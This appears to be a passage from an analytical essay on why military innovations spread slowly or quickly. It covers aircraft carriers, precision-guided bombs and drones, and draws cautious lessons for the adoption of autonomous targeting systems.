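In April 1918, five months before Argus entered service, the British government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force (RAF). According to The Naval Review's *The Dawn of Carrier Strike*, the Admiralty, which ran the navy, directed the operations of carrier aircraft, but the RAF oversaw policy, training, and the design and purchase of planes. An admiral who wanted a faster torpedo plane had to ask the RAF, whose leaders cared much more about land-based bombers. Most of the navy's experienced airmen had moved to the RAF, so few officers with a flying background were left to become admirals.

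The arrangement took a long time to undo. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible for coordinating defence, told Parliament in July 1937 that he had finished his report on the dispute (Hansard, 1937). He recommended returning the air arm to the navy. The Admiralty regained full control on 24 May 1939, about three months before the war. The RAF immediately asked for its aircrew back, according to the Fleet Air Arm Officers' Association's *On this day 24 May 1939* (2013).

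The effects of RAF control were still visible in January 1945, when British carriers attacked oil plants on Sumatra. Only 12 of the 124 planes in one raid were designed and built in Britain. The rest were built in American factories, and most of their pilots had American training. RAF control was not the only reason, since Britain was also short of factory space and American aid made it sensible to buy carrier planes abroad. Hobbs goes further in *How the Royal Navy Lost Control of Its Own Air Power*, arguing that the loss of its air arm crippled the Royal Navy for decades. He is a former naval aviator and presents the navy's side of a long dispute with the RAF.

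Horowitz puts more weight on the navy's own habits. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he argues that the Royal Navy, as the world's best user of battleships, at first valued carriers almost entirely for planes that could spot where a battleship's shells landed. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships, so they were quicker to see that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that could strike on its own.

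All three navies were attached to battleships, so that attachment probably mattered but cannot explain much of the difference between them. Control over aircraft and pilots is a clearer difference, since the American and Japanese navies kept it while the British navy lost it. Later events also fit this explanation. After the Admiralty regained the air arm in 1939, Britain was first to develop the steam catapult, the angled flight deck and the optical landing aid, all of which the US Navy adopted. Three navies are too few to prove the point, and geography is another possible cause, since Britain expected to fight within range of enemy airfields while the other two were preparing to cross an ocean.

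### Carriers beside battleships in Japan

Japan learned a good deal from Britain. A mission of former British naval airmen trained Japanese pilots from 1921, and a British test pilot made the first landing on the carrier Hosho in 1923. This tacit knowledge spread easily because Japan could hire the people who had it.

Japan's admirals remained committed to the battleship. They expected to win a war with the United States in one great gun battle in the western Pacific, and nine days after Pearl Harbor they commissioned Yamato, the largest battleship ever built. These facts are hard to reconcile with Horowitz's suggestion that Japan had little invested in battleships.

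Japan's massed carrier strikes grew out of its plan for a battle between battleships. The 1922 treaty left Japan with fewer battleships than the United States, so its planners wanted submarines and aircraft to weaken the American fleet before the main battle. Carriers had to destroy the enemy's carriers first. Because carriers were so hard to defend, the side that struck first and hardest would probably win. This was a strong reason to develop long-range planes and large formations, and officers could accept it without giving up on the battleship. The war in China gave Japan's naval pilots combat experience from 1937.

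Until April 1941, Japan's carriers usually worked in small groups attached to different fleets. The navy then put most of them into a single force, the First Air Fleet, and eight months later six of them attacked Pearl Harbor. The reorganisation was fast because the ships, planes and trained crews were already there. Even after that victory, the navy kept its old battleship doctrine. At Midway the main force of battleships, including Yamato, sailed hundreds of miles behind the carriers, too far away to help them.

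### Why so few navies followed

About fifteen states have operated ships that carry aeroplanes, but only the United States, Japan and Britain have fought with several large carriers together as a main striking force. Horowitz's data on the decades after 1945 also show that the ships spread much further than carrier warfare did, as the Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his book explains.

Second-hand carriers help to separate the effect of money from that of organisation, because a middling power could afford one. After 1945 Britain sold or transferred light carriers to Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, India, Argentina and Brazil, among others. The buyers still needed escorts, replacement pilots and years of practice. Argentina took its carrier to sea in the Falklands War of 1982 but withdrew it to coastal waters after a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano.

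Horowitz finds that a larger share of naval powers dropped out of the competition over carriers than over earlier naval innovations, because of the combined demands of carrier warfare. Some relied on an ally's fleet. Far more naval powers bought submarines and anti-ship missiles than tried to build a carrier fleet. A forecast that counts only adopters would miss this reaction, which may have changed naval warfare as much as imitation would have.

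Horowitz's most striking case is the Soviet Union, which had money and shipyards but, in his account, tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. He blames the difficulty of running the ship, launching and recovering its planes, and coordinating both with the rest of a fleet. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet navy built four ships that carried short-range jump jets. No conventional jet landed on a Soviet carrier until November 1989, 71 years after Argus entered service and two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

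The Soviet Union's failure to adopt carriers may have been partly a choice and not only a matter of inability, as with the armed groups that never took up suicide bombing. Stalin wanted carriers, but Khrushchev thought missiles had made large surface ships obsolete. Submarines and missiles were a reasonable choice for a land power whose main task at sea was to keep American carriers away.

China is a better test, because its leaders have wanted carriers. A Chinese buyer acquired an unfinished Soviet hull in 1998, the navy put it into service in 2012, and a third carrier, Fujian, followed in November 2025. None of the three has fought a battle. Horowitz judged in 2018 that the Chinese navy, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent. China therefore needed at least as long as the pioneers, even though it was rich and could study a century of other navies' experience.

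### How far the comparison holds for autonomous targeting

The lesson about officer careers applies most directly to autonomous systems. The American law of 1926 suggests that a government can shorten the delay Rosen describes by reserving certain commands for people with the new skill and letting experienced officers retrain for them. Control over purchasing also matters, because units that have to ask another organisation for every change to their autonomous systems are in a similar position to the British navy when the RAF controlled its aircraft.

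Early performance is also likely to be unclear. A drone that finds its own targets in a trial may fail once an enemy jams it or hides from it. The same trial can also persuade one general to buy and another to wait, as with Saratoga in 1929. Like the Royal Navy, established forces may use the new system to help the old one, for example by having targeting software find targets for existing artillery.

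The cost and building time of carriers are poor guides to those of autonomous targeting systems. The Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* reports that the American carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $12 billion and that France's Charles de Gaulle took twelve years to build. Small attack drones can cost less than a thousand dollars each, and software can be updated without a shipyard. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz calls it a fundamental change that so many countries can now get at least simple versions of the weapons seen in Ukraine.

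Low cost also speeds up learning. The US Navy had three carriers in 1929, and one broke down just before the exercise, so its admirals were arguing from a few days' experience with two ships. An army at war can try thousands of drones in a month and drop the designs that fail. Questions that took a dozen years to settle for carriers might take one or two for drones.

A forecaster cannot simply subtract shipbuilding time from the 20 years between Langley and Midway, because the delays overlapped. During the more than five years that Saratoga spent in conversion, the navy was using Langley to work out how to handle planes on a deck, and Congress was changing the rules on command. Removing one delay might therefore save much less time than its length suggests. Twenty years is probably too long for small drones and targeting software. It is a more plausible starting point for large uncrewed warships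 and combat aircraft, which still cost a great deal and would take over jobs that senior officers have spent their careers learning.

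## Why did precision-guided weapons take decades to change how air forces fight?

Unlike aircraft carriers, guided bombs don't need a shipyard. They can be carried by planes an air force already owns, and they cost far less than those planes. Even so, 48 years passed between the first sinking of a battleship by guided bombs, in 1943, and the 1991 Gulf War, which persuaded the US Air Force to build its attack plans around such weapons. By comparison, the US Navy took 20 years to get from its first carrier to the Battle of Midway.

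### A bomb that worked in 1968

In September 1943, fifteen German bombers attacked the Italian fleet as it sailed to surrender to the Allies. Each carried one Fritz X, a bomb that a crewman steered by radio as he watched it fall. Two of the bombs hit and sank the battleship Roma. American crews in the same war landed only 16 per cent of their unguided bombs within 1,000 feet of the target, according to *Precision-Guided Munitions* (Hoehn, 2021).

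The guided weapons of the 1940s were too few and too experimental to affect the outcome of the Second World War, according to Barry Watts (2007) in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*. Watts, the main historian of what followed, flew F-4 fighters in Vietnam and later studied the effects of bombing for the official survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War. In the late 1960s, the United States got its first guided bomb that it could use in large numbers. Army engineers developed the laser that guided it, and the Air Force paid two firms to design a kit that would make ordinary bombs laser-guided. Texas Instruments won with the cheaper design, which let it make eight test drops to its rival's four and so gave it more chances to fix faults.

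In early laser-guided bombing, one F-4 flew a steady banked turn around the target while a crewman held a laser on it. A second F-4 dived from above 20,000 feet and released the bomb into the cone of air where its sensor could detect the reflected light. At 12,000 feet above the target, the cone was about 6,000 feet across, so the pilot's aim no longer had to be perfect. But the air had to be clear, and the first plane had to keep circling predictably for the roughly 30 seconds the bomb took to fall.

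Crews dropped 76 of these bombs in a combat trial between May and August 1968, and more than half were direct hits. Pilots aiming by eye at heavily defended targets in North Vietnam had been landing only about half their bombs within 500 feet of the target. In 1969 the Air Force dropped 1,601 of the larger model, and 61 per cent were direct hits.

The best-known success of laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam War came at the Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried supplies towards South Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968, American planes flew about 870 sorties against it and lost eleven aircraft without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, fourteen F-4s attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 ordinary ones, and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. No train crossed for the rest of the year, although trucks were soon using it. Two weeks earlier, cloud had kept crews from using laser-guided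 bombs there.

Around Hanoi, where a circling plane would have been an easy target for guns and missiles, crews needed a pod called Pave Knife, which kept the laser on the target while the plane manoeuvred. The Air Force had six pods in April 1972 and lost two in July. General John Vogt, who commanded the air force in the theatre, planned his part of the campaign around the pods and sent large escorts to protect them. Laser-guided bombs were much easier to get, and the Air Force used nearly 10,500 of them in the thirteen months from February 1972, according to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013). They still made up, at most, about a third of one per cent of the tonnage that American aircraft dropped in South-East Asia between 1962 and 1973.

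### Nineteen years of reluctance

After Vietnam the Air Force improved its laser-guided bombs but did not plan to depend on them. Vogt, who knew well what the bombs could do, stressed their limits when he took command of the US air forces in Europe. He pointed out that Europe was dark or cloudy for much of the year, and that in eleven days of bombing North Vietnam in December 1972 the weather had allowed laser guidance for only one eight-hour period.

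Unguided bombing was also improving. The F-16 had a computer that showed the pilot where an ordinary bomb would land, and in peacetime competitions its pilots were so accurate that many officers saw little reason to pay for guided bombs. But the computer's error was an angle, so bombs missed by more when pilots released them from farther away. Watts gives the example of a 45-degree dive with an error of five milliradians, or five feet for every thousand feet between plane and target. A pilot who releases at an altitude of 3,500 feet is about 4,950 feet from the target and misses by about 25 feet. At 18,000 feet, the distance is about 25,500 feet and the miss is 127 feet. A 2,000-pound bomb must land within 15 to 20 feet of most targets to destroy them.

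Pilots in those competitions could fly low because nobody was shooting at them. *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, a study by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, notes that crews had trained for low-altitude attacks before the Gulf War but gave them up early in the campaign. They then had to bomb from higher up, where their sensors and weapons worked less well.

Watts also blames the culture of fighter squadrons, where a pilot's standing depended on how well he could dive-bomb by hand. A laser-guided bomb made that skill less valuable. Commanders also preferred to spend money on new planes rather than on better munitions. This is close to what Horowitz means by a narrow critical task focus. Watts admits, however, that he finds it hard to fully explain the long delay.

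Vogt's worry about the weather was reasonable, and crews had few good ways to use the bombs at night until the 1980s. But the Air Force was also slow to investigate problems it could have found or fixed. Partly because crews could not practise with live laser-guided bombs in central Europe, it did not learn until the late 1980s that humid European air weakened lasers more than the air over Vietnam had. In the same years, it and the Navy successfully tested a tail kit that steered bombs through cloud with motion sensors, but neither service turned the kit into a full weapons programme until after the Gulf War. Motion sensors alone gave an accuracy of only about 30 metres, and the satellites that would improve on this were not all in orbit. These limits partly justified waiting, but they don't explain why the services showed so little interest.

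### The Gulf War and the satellite-guided bomb

By January 1991, General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign, had many more of the planes Vogt had lacked. Over a hundred of his planes could find a target and guide a laser bomb to it, many of them at night. The Air Force as a whole still expected ordinary bombs to do most of the damage, but a small group of planners, including Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, decided to rely on guided ones.

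In the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 stealth bomber flew 2 per cent of the sorties but struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. According to the official survey, nearly 80 per cent of its bombs hit. Congress's auditors, the GAO, later argued that the rate might have been as low as 55 per cent, largely because the evidence for some hits was poor. Watts replies that even 55 per cent would have been enough to transform air attack. The GAO also questioned whether the services should rely so heavily on guided weapons in future, since a mixture of guided and unguided weapons had succeeded in 1991. After the war, though, the Air Force made a lasting commitment to guided weapons.

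Air forces still needed a guided bomb that worked in bad weather. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates using GPS and its own motion sensors, so nobody has to see the target or point a laser at it. The program's managers set a firm price limit at the start, and kits bought up to 2005 cost about $21,400 each on average, compared with nearly $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. In the briefing *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*, Watts (2006) put the cost of using 250 weapons a day for 30 days at $180 million for JDAMs and $14.7 billion for Tomahawks. An air force could therefore use JDAMs against ordinary targets, but had to save cruise missiles for the most important or best defended ones.

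The JDAM entered service in December 1998. Only the B-2 bomber could carry it over Kosovo the next year, but by late 2001 several types of aircraft could, and it made up 57 per cent of the guided weapons American forces used in the first six months in Afghanistan. It gained general acceptance about three years after entering service, whereas the laser-guided bomb took 23 years from its first combat trial. The JDAM was accepted faster because the air force already had planners, crews and commanders who wanted accurate bombs.

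| Campaign | Guided weapons used | Guided share of all munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 17,162 | 6–8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 6,708 | about 30% |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 12,001 | 55–60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 17,799 | 60–68% |
| Iraq and Syria, 2015–17 | most of about 98,000 | nearly all |

The counts for the first four campaigns come from Watts's briefing. For 1991, Hoehn gives the lower share and Watts the higher. The shares for Kosovo and Afghanistan are approximate because published totals differ. For 2003, Watts puts the share at over 60 per cent. An official Air Force report, covered in Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003), put it at 68 per cent of 29,199 munitions. The last row, from Hoehn, includes weapons that allies dropped.

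On a graph, the guided share of munitions would stay near the bottom from 1943 to 1991, climb steeply for about twelve years and then level off near the top. This is the S-shaped curve of a successful innovation, with an unusually long flat start. The share rose mainly because the number of unguided munitions the United States used fell from over 210,000 in 1991 to under 10,000 in 2003. It used almost as many guided weapons in 1991 as in 2003, so a forecaster who had tracked only that number would have missed most of the change.

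### Pods, crews and coordinates

Once the basic bomb worked, most of the delay came from everything it depended on. The Army's Copperhead artillery shell, which used the same laser guidance, is a good example. A soldier near the front, possibly under fire, had to hold a laser on the target for the last 13 seconds of the shell's flight while staying in radio contact with a gun crew miles away. The shell's electronics also had to survive being fired from a gun. The Army planned to buy 133,000 shells but bought about 25,000, and it fired only about 90 in the Gulf War.

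Even after laser-guided bombs had been in service for decades, problems with training and equipment could still limit their accuracy. In the first months in Afghanistan, about half of the laser-guided bombs that Navy planes dropped on air-defence targets missed. Watts says the likely reasons were that the crews had not practised much with the bombs and that one of the Navy's main laser pods was unreliable and made the pilot track the target by hand.

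Small stocks also limited the use of precision-guided weapons. According to Hoehn, cost restricted the supply of laser-guided bombs in 1991, when a kit cost about $20,000. Aircraft carriers had little room to store them, so the Navy saved most of its supply for the ground offensive, which lasted only 100 hours. In *Precision* (2003), Tirpak writes that the Air Force quickly used up its available JDAMs once planners saw what the weapon could do. Watts thinks the alarm over stocks in late 2001 was exaggerated, since the United States had about 11,500 JDAM kits in October and its stock was falling by only about 1,500 a month. The Pentagon still paid for a second production line.

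The hardest part of using precision-guided weapons was knowing where the target was. In the Gulf War, aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but the official survey could not confirm any of them. The launchers came out of hiding, fired and left before a plane could attack, so better bombs would not have helped. Ten years later, American ground troops in Afghanistan had serious trouble passing target coordinates to aircraft, according to Route Fifty's *GAO cites barriers in military communications* (2004).

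A precision-guided bomb will hit the wrong building if its crew has the wrong coordinates. In May 1999 a B-2 dropped JDAMs that worked properly but hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because American intelligence had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency.

The United States became much faster at using information. In 1991, about 20 per cent of sorties received their target, or a new one, after take-off. In Iraq in 2003, according to initial figures, more than 90 per cent received updated target information in flight. During a three-day sandstorm in March 2003, radar planes tracked Iraqi vehicles whose commanders probably thought the storm hid them, and other planes destroyed many of the vehicles with JDAMs. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004) credits both better networks and precision weapons for American combat power in these wars. But a fast strike could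 still fail if the information was wrong. On 7 April 2003, four JDAMs hit a building in Baghdad 47 minutes after a report that Saddam Hussein was there. He survived, and American troops captured him eight months later.

### Spread to other countries

Thomas Mahnken, a historian of military technology, argued in *Weapons* (2011) that two decades of clear American advantage in precision weapons were ending as other states and armed groups acquired these weapons and ways to counter them. But two years later, Watts described long-range precision strike as still "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military".

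They disagree less than it seems, because Watts distinguished weapons that can hit a fixed or visible target without much help from those that depend on a network to find a target and direct a weapon to it within minutes. He agreed that the first group would spread quickly, and listed ten countries that already made guided rockets, shells or short-range missiles. These networks spread slowly because they were difficult to build and because few other states needed to attack moving targets on the far side of the world.

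Europe's difficulty was largely money. Britain and France had the technical skill to build such networks but would not pay for them, and many European air forces stocked too few guided weapons to sustain a long campaign. Eleven weeks into NATO's bombing of Libya in 2011, Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, complained that many allies were running short of munitions and that the United States had to make up the difference.

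Soviet officers wrote about precision networks in the 1980s, before the Americans had built one, and Russia inherited their ideas. But after the Cold War it had neither the money to build such a network nor, in Watts's view, a pressing need for one. In Syria from 2015, Russian planes mostly dropped unguided bombs with the help of an aiming computer, much as the US Air Force had once planned to do with the F-16. Russia began fitting cheap guidance kits to large numbers of old bombs only after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and found that its planes could not safely fly over their targets.

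China prepared more steadily, with Taiwan and the American navy in mind. By 2013 its short-range missiles threatened Taiwan, and it was developing a ballistic missile, the DF-21D, to hit aircraft carriers. In 2021, Hoehn listed both the DF-21D, with a range of about 1,500 kilometres, and the longer-range DF-26 among China's anti-ship weapons. Analysts disagree about how well these missiles would work. A carrier moves while the missile is in flight, so China would have to find the ship, follow it and send updates during the attack. It has never had to do this in a war.

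### What guided bombs suggest about autonomous targeting

The US Air Force had an early chance to field an autonomous weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, but it never entered service. From 1998 the Air Force worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on this small flying munition, which was designed to search up to 50 square kilometres, compare the objects it detected with a stored catalogue of targets, and attack. The recognition software was supposed to be the hardest part, but Watts reports that it did surprisingly well in tests. Air Force leaders still insisted on adding a data link so that a person could intervene.

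Watts blames a cultural reluctance to let software decide what to attack. That is plausible, but his evidence is mostly the data link and the Army's decision to drop a similar weapon, and cost was also a concern in that decision. The expected price of the Air Force's munition had risen too, from $33,000 to about $75,000. Success against catalogued targets on a test range is also weak evidence of how often the munition would have attacked the wrong vehicle in a war.

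The history of guided bombs shows that forecasters can predict adoption better by counting what a force needs to use a weapon than by looking at the date of the first successful test. In 1972 they could have counted laser pods, and in 1991 the planes that could guide a bomb at night. For autonomous targeting, they should probably count the units that have suitable sensors, reliable data links, up-to-date information about enemy equipment, and crews who train with all of these. Forces that already have these may adopt a new targeting system as quickly as the US Air Force adopted the JDAM, while others could own the same system for years without being able to do much with it.

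Improving the old method can also delay adoption of the new one. If jamming is light and human operators are plentiful, an army may decide that skilled pilots with good cameras are accurate enough, as the Air Force did with the F-16. In peacetime, it may not notice that mistake for decades, though a war can reveal it quickly.

A serious objection is that cheap processors can now replace much of the expensive supporting equipment that was once needed. In 1999 a laser-targeting pod for an F-16 cost $3.2 million. A small drone can now carry a camera, a computer and software that tracks a target for a tiny fraction of that price. NDU Press (2020) attributes the rapid improvement of drones to commercial demand. Watts describes a similar example in artillery, a guidance kit that screws into the nose of a shell and is intended to cost under $3,000. At a range of 30 kilometres, half of the guided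 shells should land within 30 metres of the target, compared with 260 metres for unguided ones.

The objection is largely right for short-range attacks. A drone crew looking for vehicles a few kilometres away can find its own targets, and a processor on the drone can replace the pod and some of the pilot's skill. But for attacks far behind the front, someone still has to know roughly where to send the weapon and whether the target has moved. A munition that searches for its own target can work with less precise information, but a search area of 50 square kilometres is small compared with a country, or with the desert where Iraq's missile crews could hide in 1991.

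## Why did drones spread slowly for decades and then quickly?

The US Air Force flew more than 3,400 drone sorties in the Vietnam War, mostly to photograph places too dangerous for crewed planes. Two decades later, in the 1991 Gulf War, it was the only US service without even an experimental drone. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) traces how the service ended up without drones despite that experience.

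People flew most of the drones in this history remotely, so they were not autonomous weapons, but they are the closest precedent. Large reusable drones cost millions of dollars each, and it took half a century for about twenty states to be able to strike with them. Small, cheap drones spread much faster. Hardly any army had them in quantity in early 2022, and drones are now the largest single source of casualties in Ukraine, according to IISS's *UAVs, ISR, Deterrence and War* (2026).

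### Israeli cameras over the Bekaa Valley

Israel's first drones were model aeroplanes. Shabtai Brill, an intelligence officer, got the idea in a model shop in the United States, and in 1969 Israel began flying them with cameras over Egyptian and Jordanian outposts. The air force then formed a permanent squadron and bought larger drones from an American company (Tovy, 2024, *Defending the Sky*).

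The 1973 war gave Israel a much stronger reason to want drones. Israel lost about a hundred planes in the war, many to Egyptian and Syrian missiles and guns. On the second day, Israeli pilots attacked Syria's missile batteries using outdated information about their locations. They hit two batteries and lost six Phantom fighters. The air force had sent decoy drones ahead so that the Syrians would waste missiles on them, but it launched the decoys too early, so the planes did not arrive while the batteries were reloading.

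Israeli companies started work on reconnaissance drones the next year. The armed forces adopted the Mastiff in 1978 and the Scout in 1979. By 1982 Israel was routinely using both to watch Syria's 19 missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley and to help record their radar frequencies. It destroyed nearly all of the batteries when it attacked that June, thirteen years after the first drone trials. The case could support both Posen's and Horowitz's explanations, because Israel feared defeat and its armed forces had just had a severe shock.

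After the US Army failed with its own drone, Aquila, Navy Secretary John Lehman sent an aide to Israel to look at the alternatives, according to Douglas Bloomfield's summary of the naval historian Norman Polmar. *Unmanned Aviation* reports that more than 20 countries bought Israeli drones. Most of these aircraft carried cameras rather than weapons.

### Why the US Air Force gave up its drones

The National Reconnaissance Office, a secret intelligence agency, paid for the American drones of the Vietnam War. It was willing to pay for speed, and the special office that managed its drones could develop a new model in about a year. When the Air Force improved one of its reconnaissance drones through the normal purchasing system in the 1970s, the work took about five years, too long to affect the war.

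The Air Force was still enthusiastic. In 1970 it produced a study forecasting that by 1985 drones would supplement crewed aircraft in all the traditional missions of its tactical forces and replace them in some, but when 1985 came it had no drones in service.

Ehrhard mostly blames the technology. Pilots flew the drones through a radio link that an enemy could jam, and a drone's navigation became less accurate the longer it flew. The Air Force had tolerated these weaknesses over Vietnam, but it was now planning for a war in Europe against Soviet forces with far better jammers. Cost was another problem. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, predicted that attack drones would cost $200,000 each, when even cruise missiles, which are simpler, cost over $1 million. The F-117 stealth bomber and the cruise missile were also better at hitting heavily defended targets. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range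 missiles added a legal barrier, since its wording also covered armed ground-launched drones.

Ehrhard searched for cases of pilots blocking drones to protect their own jobs, a more popular explanation for the slow spread, and found "none of any consequence". He points out that the bomber generals of the 1950s and 1960s had built up a force of nuclear missiles, even though missiles threatened their way of life far more than drones did. He worked for the Air Force's chief of staff when the study came out, so he was not a neutral observer. But his account is convincing for the period before 1990, because the drones of that time crashed, overran their budgets and lost to better weapons.

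### Predator and the reluctant aviators

Predator, the drone that ended this slow period, came from outside the armed services. It was based on Amber, which the Israeli designer Abraham Karem developed for the research agency DARPA in a project that failed, and on a smaller drone that the CIA was preparing for the Balkans. By the 1990s, drones could find their position by GPS, and commercial satellites could relay video and a pilot's commands beyond the horizon. Predator first flew in July 1994 and was flying surveillance missions over the war in Bosnia a year later.

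The Air Force had declined to run those flights. But its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, saw that some service would field Predator, most likely the Army, which was crashing another drone at an alarming rate. "If the Army took Predator, they would just screw it up," he said. He set up a drone squadron in August 1995, months before the Pentagon chose the Air Force to own the aircraft. Pentagon testers found Predator unreliable and poorly documented, and its first squadron commander remembered having to create maintenance procedures from scratch.

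Over Kosovo in 1999, Predator crews could find a target but needed a crewed plane to attack it. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) follows the effort to arm the drone from that spring. Engineers fired a Hellfire anti-tank missile from a Predator in February 2001, after government lawyers decided this would not break the 1987 treaty. Treaties did little to prevent arming once senior officers wanted it, although Ehrhard, whose history stops in 2000, had thought they left drones only a slim chance of carrying weapons. Predators with missiles flew over Afghanistan on the first night of the war, 7 October 2001. By 2008 the American forces had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001, although most were small and unarmed.

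Scholars disagree about how willingly the Air Force adopted drones. DeVore (2020), in *Reluctant innovators?*, argues that services run by pilots never chose to put drones ahead of crewed planes, and that politicians did not know enough to force them to. He says the pilots gave in because of competition from the CIA, the army and the navy's surface fleet. The political scientist Caitlin Lee calls the Air Force's handling of Predator "uneven and halting" and attributes this to conflicting norms within the service.

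Fogleman's own explanation, which Ehrhard reports, fits DeVore's account better than Ehrhard's. The record after 2000 is also evidence against the idea that the Air Force embraced drones. Lee notes that Congress routinely paid for more Predators than the Air Force had requested. In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, was still publicly pressing the service to do more for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Until the Air Force began adding bases in 2016, drone pilots had only one wing they could hope to command. In Rosen's theory, such commands are a condition for peacetime innovation, but the wars made drone use routine years before drone pilots had those career prospects.

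The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald explain the spread of drones through officials' beliefs. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a review of their 2025 book, highlights the beliefs that new technology would inevitably bring a military revolution and that the public would not accept casualties. Wars and other shocks gave officials who held these beliefs a chance to act on them. Schneider and Macdonald think the US Air Force, despite being a service of pilots, adopted drones because it was insecure about its independence and did not want others to control the mission.

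The reviewer finds it hard to tell whether the believers or the wars themselves did more to spread drones. Another reviewer, writing in Studies in Intelligence (*The Hand Behind Unmanned*, 2026), objects that the book has almost nothing on the CIA, which helped create Predator. That is a serious gap if DeVore is right that competition from the CIA was one of the main pressures on the Air Force.

### China and Turkey as suppliers

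For ten years after the war in Afghanistan began, armed drones barely spread. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011, according to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Eighteen more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of these bought them from China, while the United States exported them only to France.

American export rules help explain why the pace changed. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, members mostly refuse to sell missiles that can carry more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres. The agreement treated drones as a kind of missile because most drones in 1987 flew one way. China is not a member, and says the drones it exports fall just below the limits. The United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates,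 which then bought Chinese ones.

Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had overtaken China and was the largest supplier. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, records 633 transfers of military drones of all kinds between 1995 and September 2023. The wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine gave Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 good publicity, and Turkish makers delivered quickly. From 2018, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones, of which Turkey made 65 per cent, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. All six countries that got their first military drones in 2022 bought the TB2.

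The same data show that a forecast dated from a weapon's invention can predict its spread decades too early. Loitering munitions appeared in the late 1980s, but few countries wanted them until Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenia in 2020. Horowitz would call that war a demonstration point.

The number of states with armed drones depends on whether one counts those that have obtained them or those that operate them. Horowitz and his co-authors count 21 states that had obtained them by 2019. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) confirmed only 12 that were operating them, out of 95 with military drones of any kind. It listed another 22 that were buying or developing armed drones, or had once operated them and probably no longer did. Some of the 21 states may therefore have obtained armed drones that they could not yet use or could not keep in use.

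### What the statistics say about buyers

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset of which countries acquire drones and found that a country's interests and its capacity both mattered. States with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes in between. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated models.

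A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), looked only at armed drones and examined which countries pursued and obtained them from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference. From 2011, when China entered the market, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, the same scholars reported that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue them, which suggests that some governments wanted the status of owning armed drones as much as they wanted to use them.

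Demand alone does not easily explain why autocrats in particular acquired more drones after 2010. The Arab uprisings, which began around then, may have given several of the buyers a new reason to want them, so the statistics do not fully isolate China's effect. Four governments went to China after Washington refused them, which is more direct evidence that supply had been the obstacle.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were exaggerated. They examined loitering munitions, reconnaissance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, France and Germany had struggled to produce or adopt them. Building an advanced drone takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a newcomer cannot quickly acquire, and using one also requires bases, communications and people who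 can interpret the data it collects.

Their argument about building holds up fairly well. Most of the new owners imported their drones, and the finding about technological capacity in *Droning On* also supports it. Turkey is an exception, a middle-income country that became the leading exporter, though with a fairly simple aircraft. The argument about use has held up less well. Burkina Faso, one of the poorest countries in the world, has attacked insurgents with Turkish drones, and Human Rights Watch has reported significant civilian casualties from the strikes, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). Poor infrastructure may have made the strikes less accurate, but it did not prevent them.

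In the same year, Horowitz himself, writing with Kreps and Fuhrmann, predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would "not play a decisive role in interstate conflicts" because air defences could shoot them down. This was reasonable for large drones. Ukraine's TB2s had some early successes in 2022, but Ukraine mostly kept them away from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. But the prediction concerned the drones in arsenals at the time, and did not account for drones so cheap that a force can lose most of them and still benefit overall.

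### From hobby shop to mass production in Ukraine

Armed groups saw the possibilities of consumer drones before most armies did. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that Islamic State needed very little technical expertise to fit these drones with release mechanisms for grenades and mortar shells. Few regular armies copied the method on any scale.

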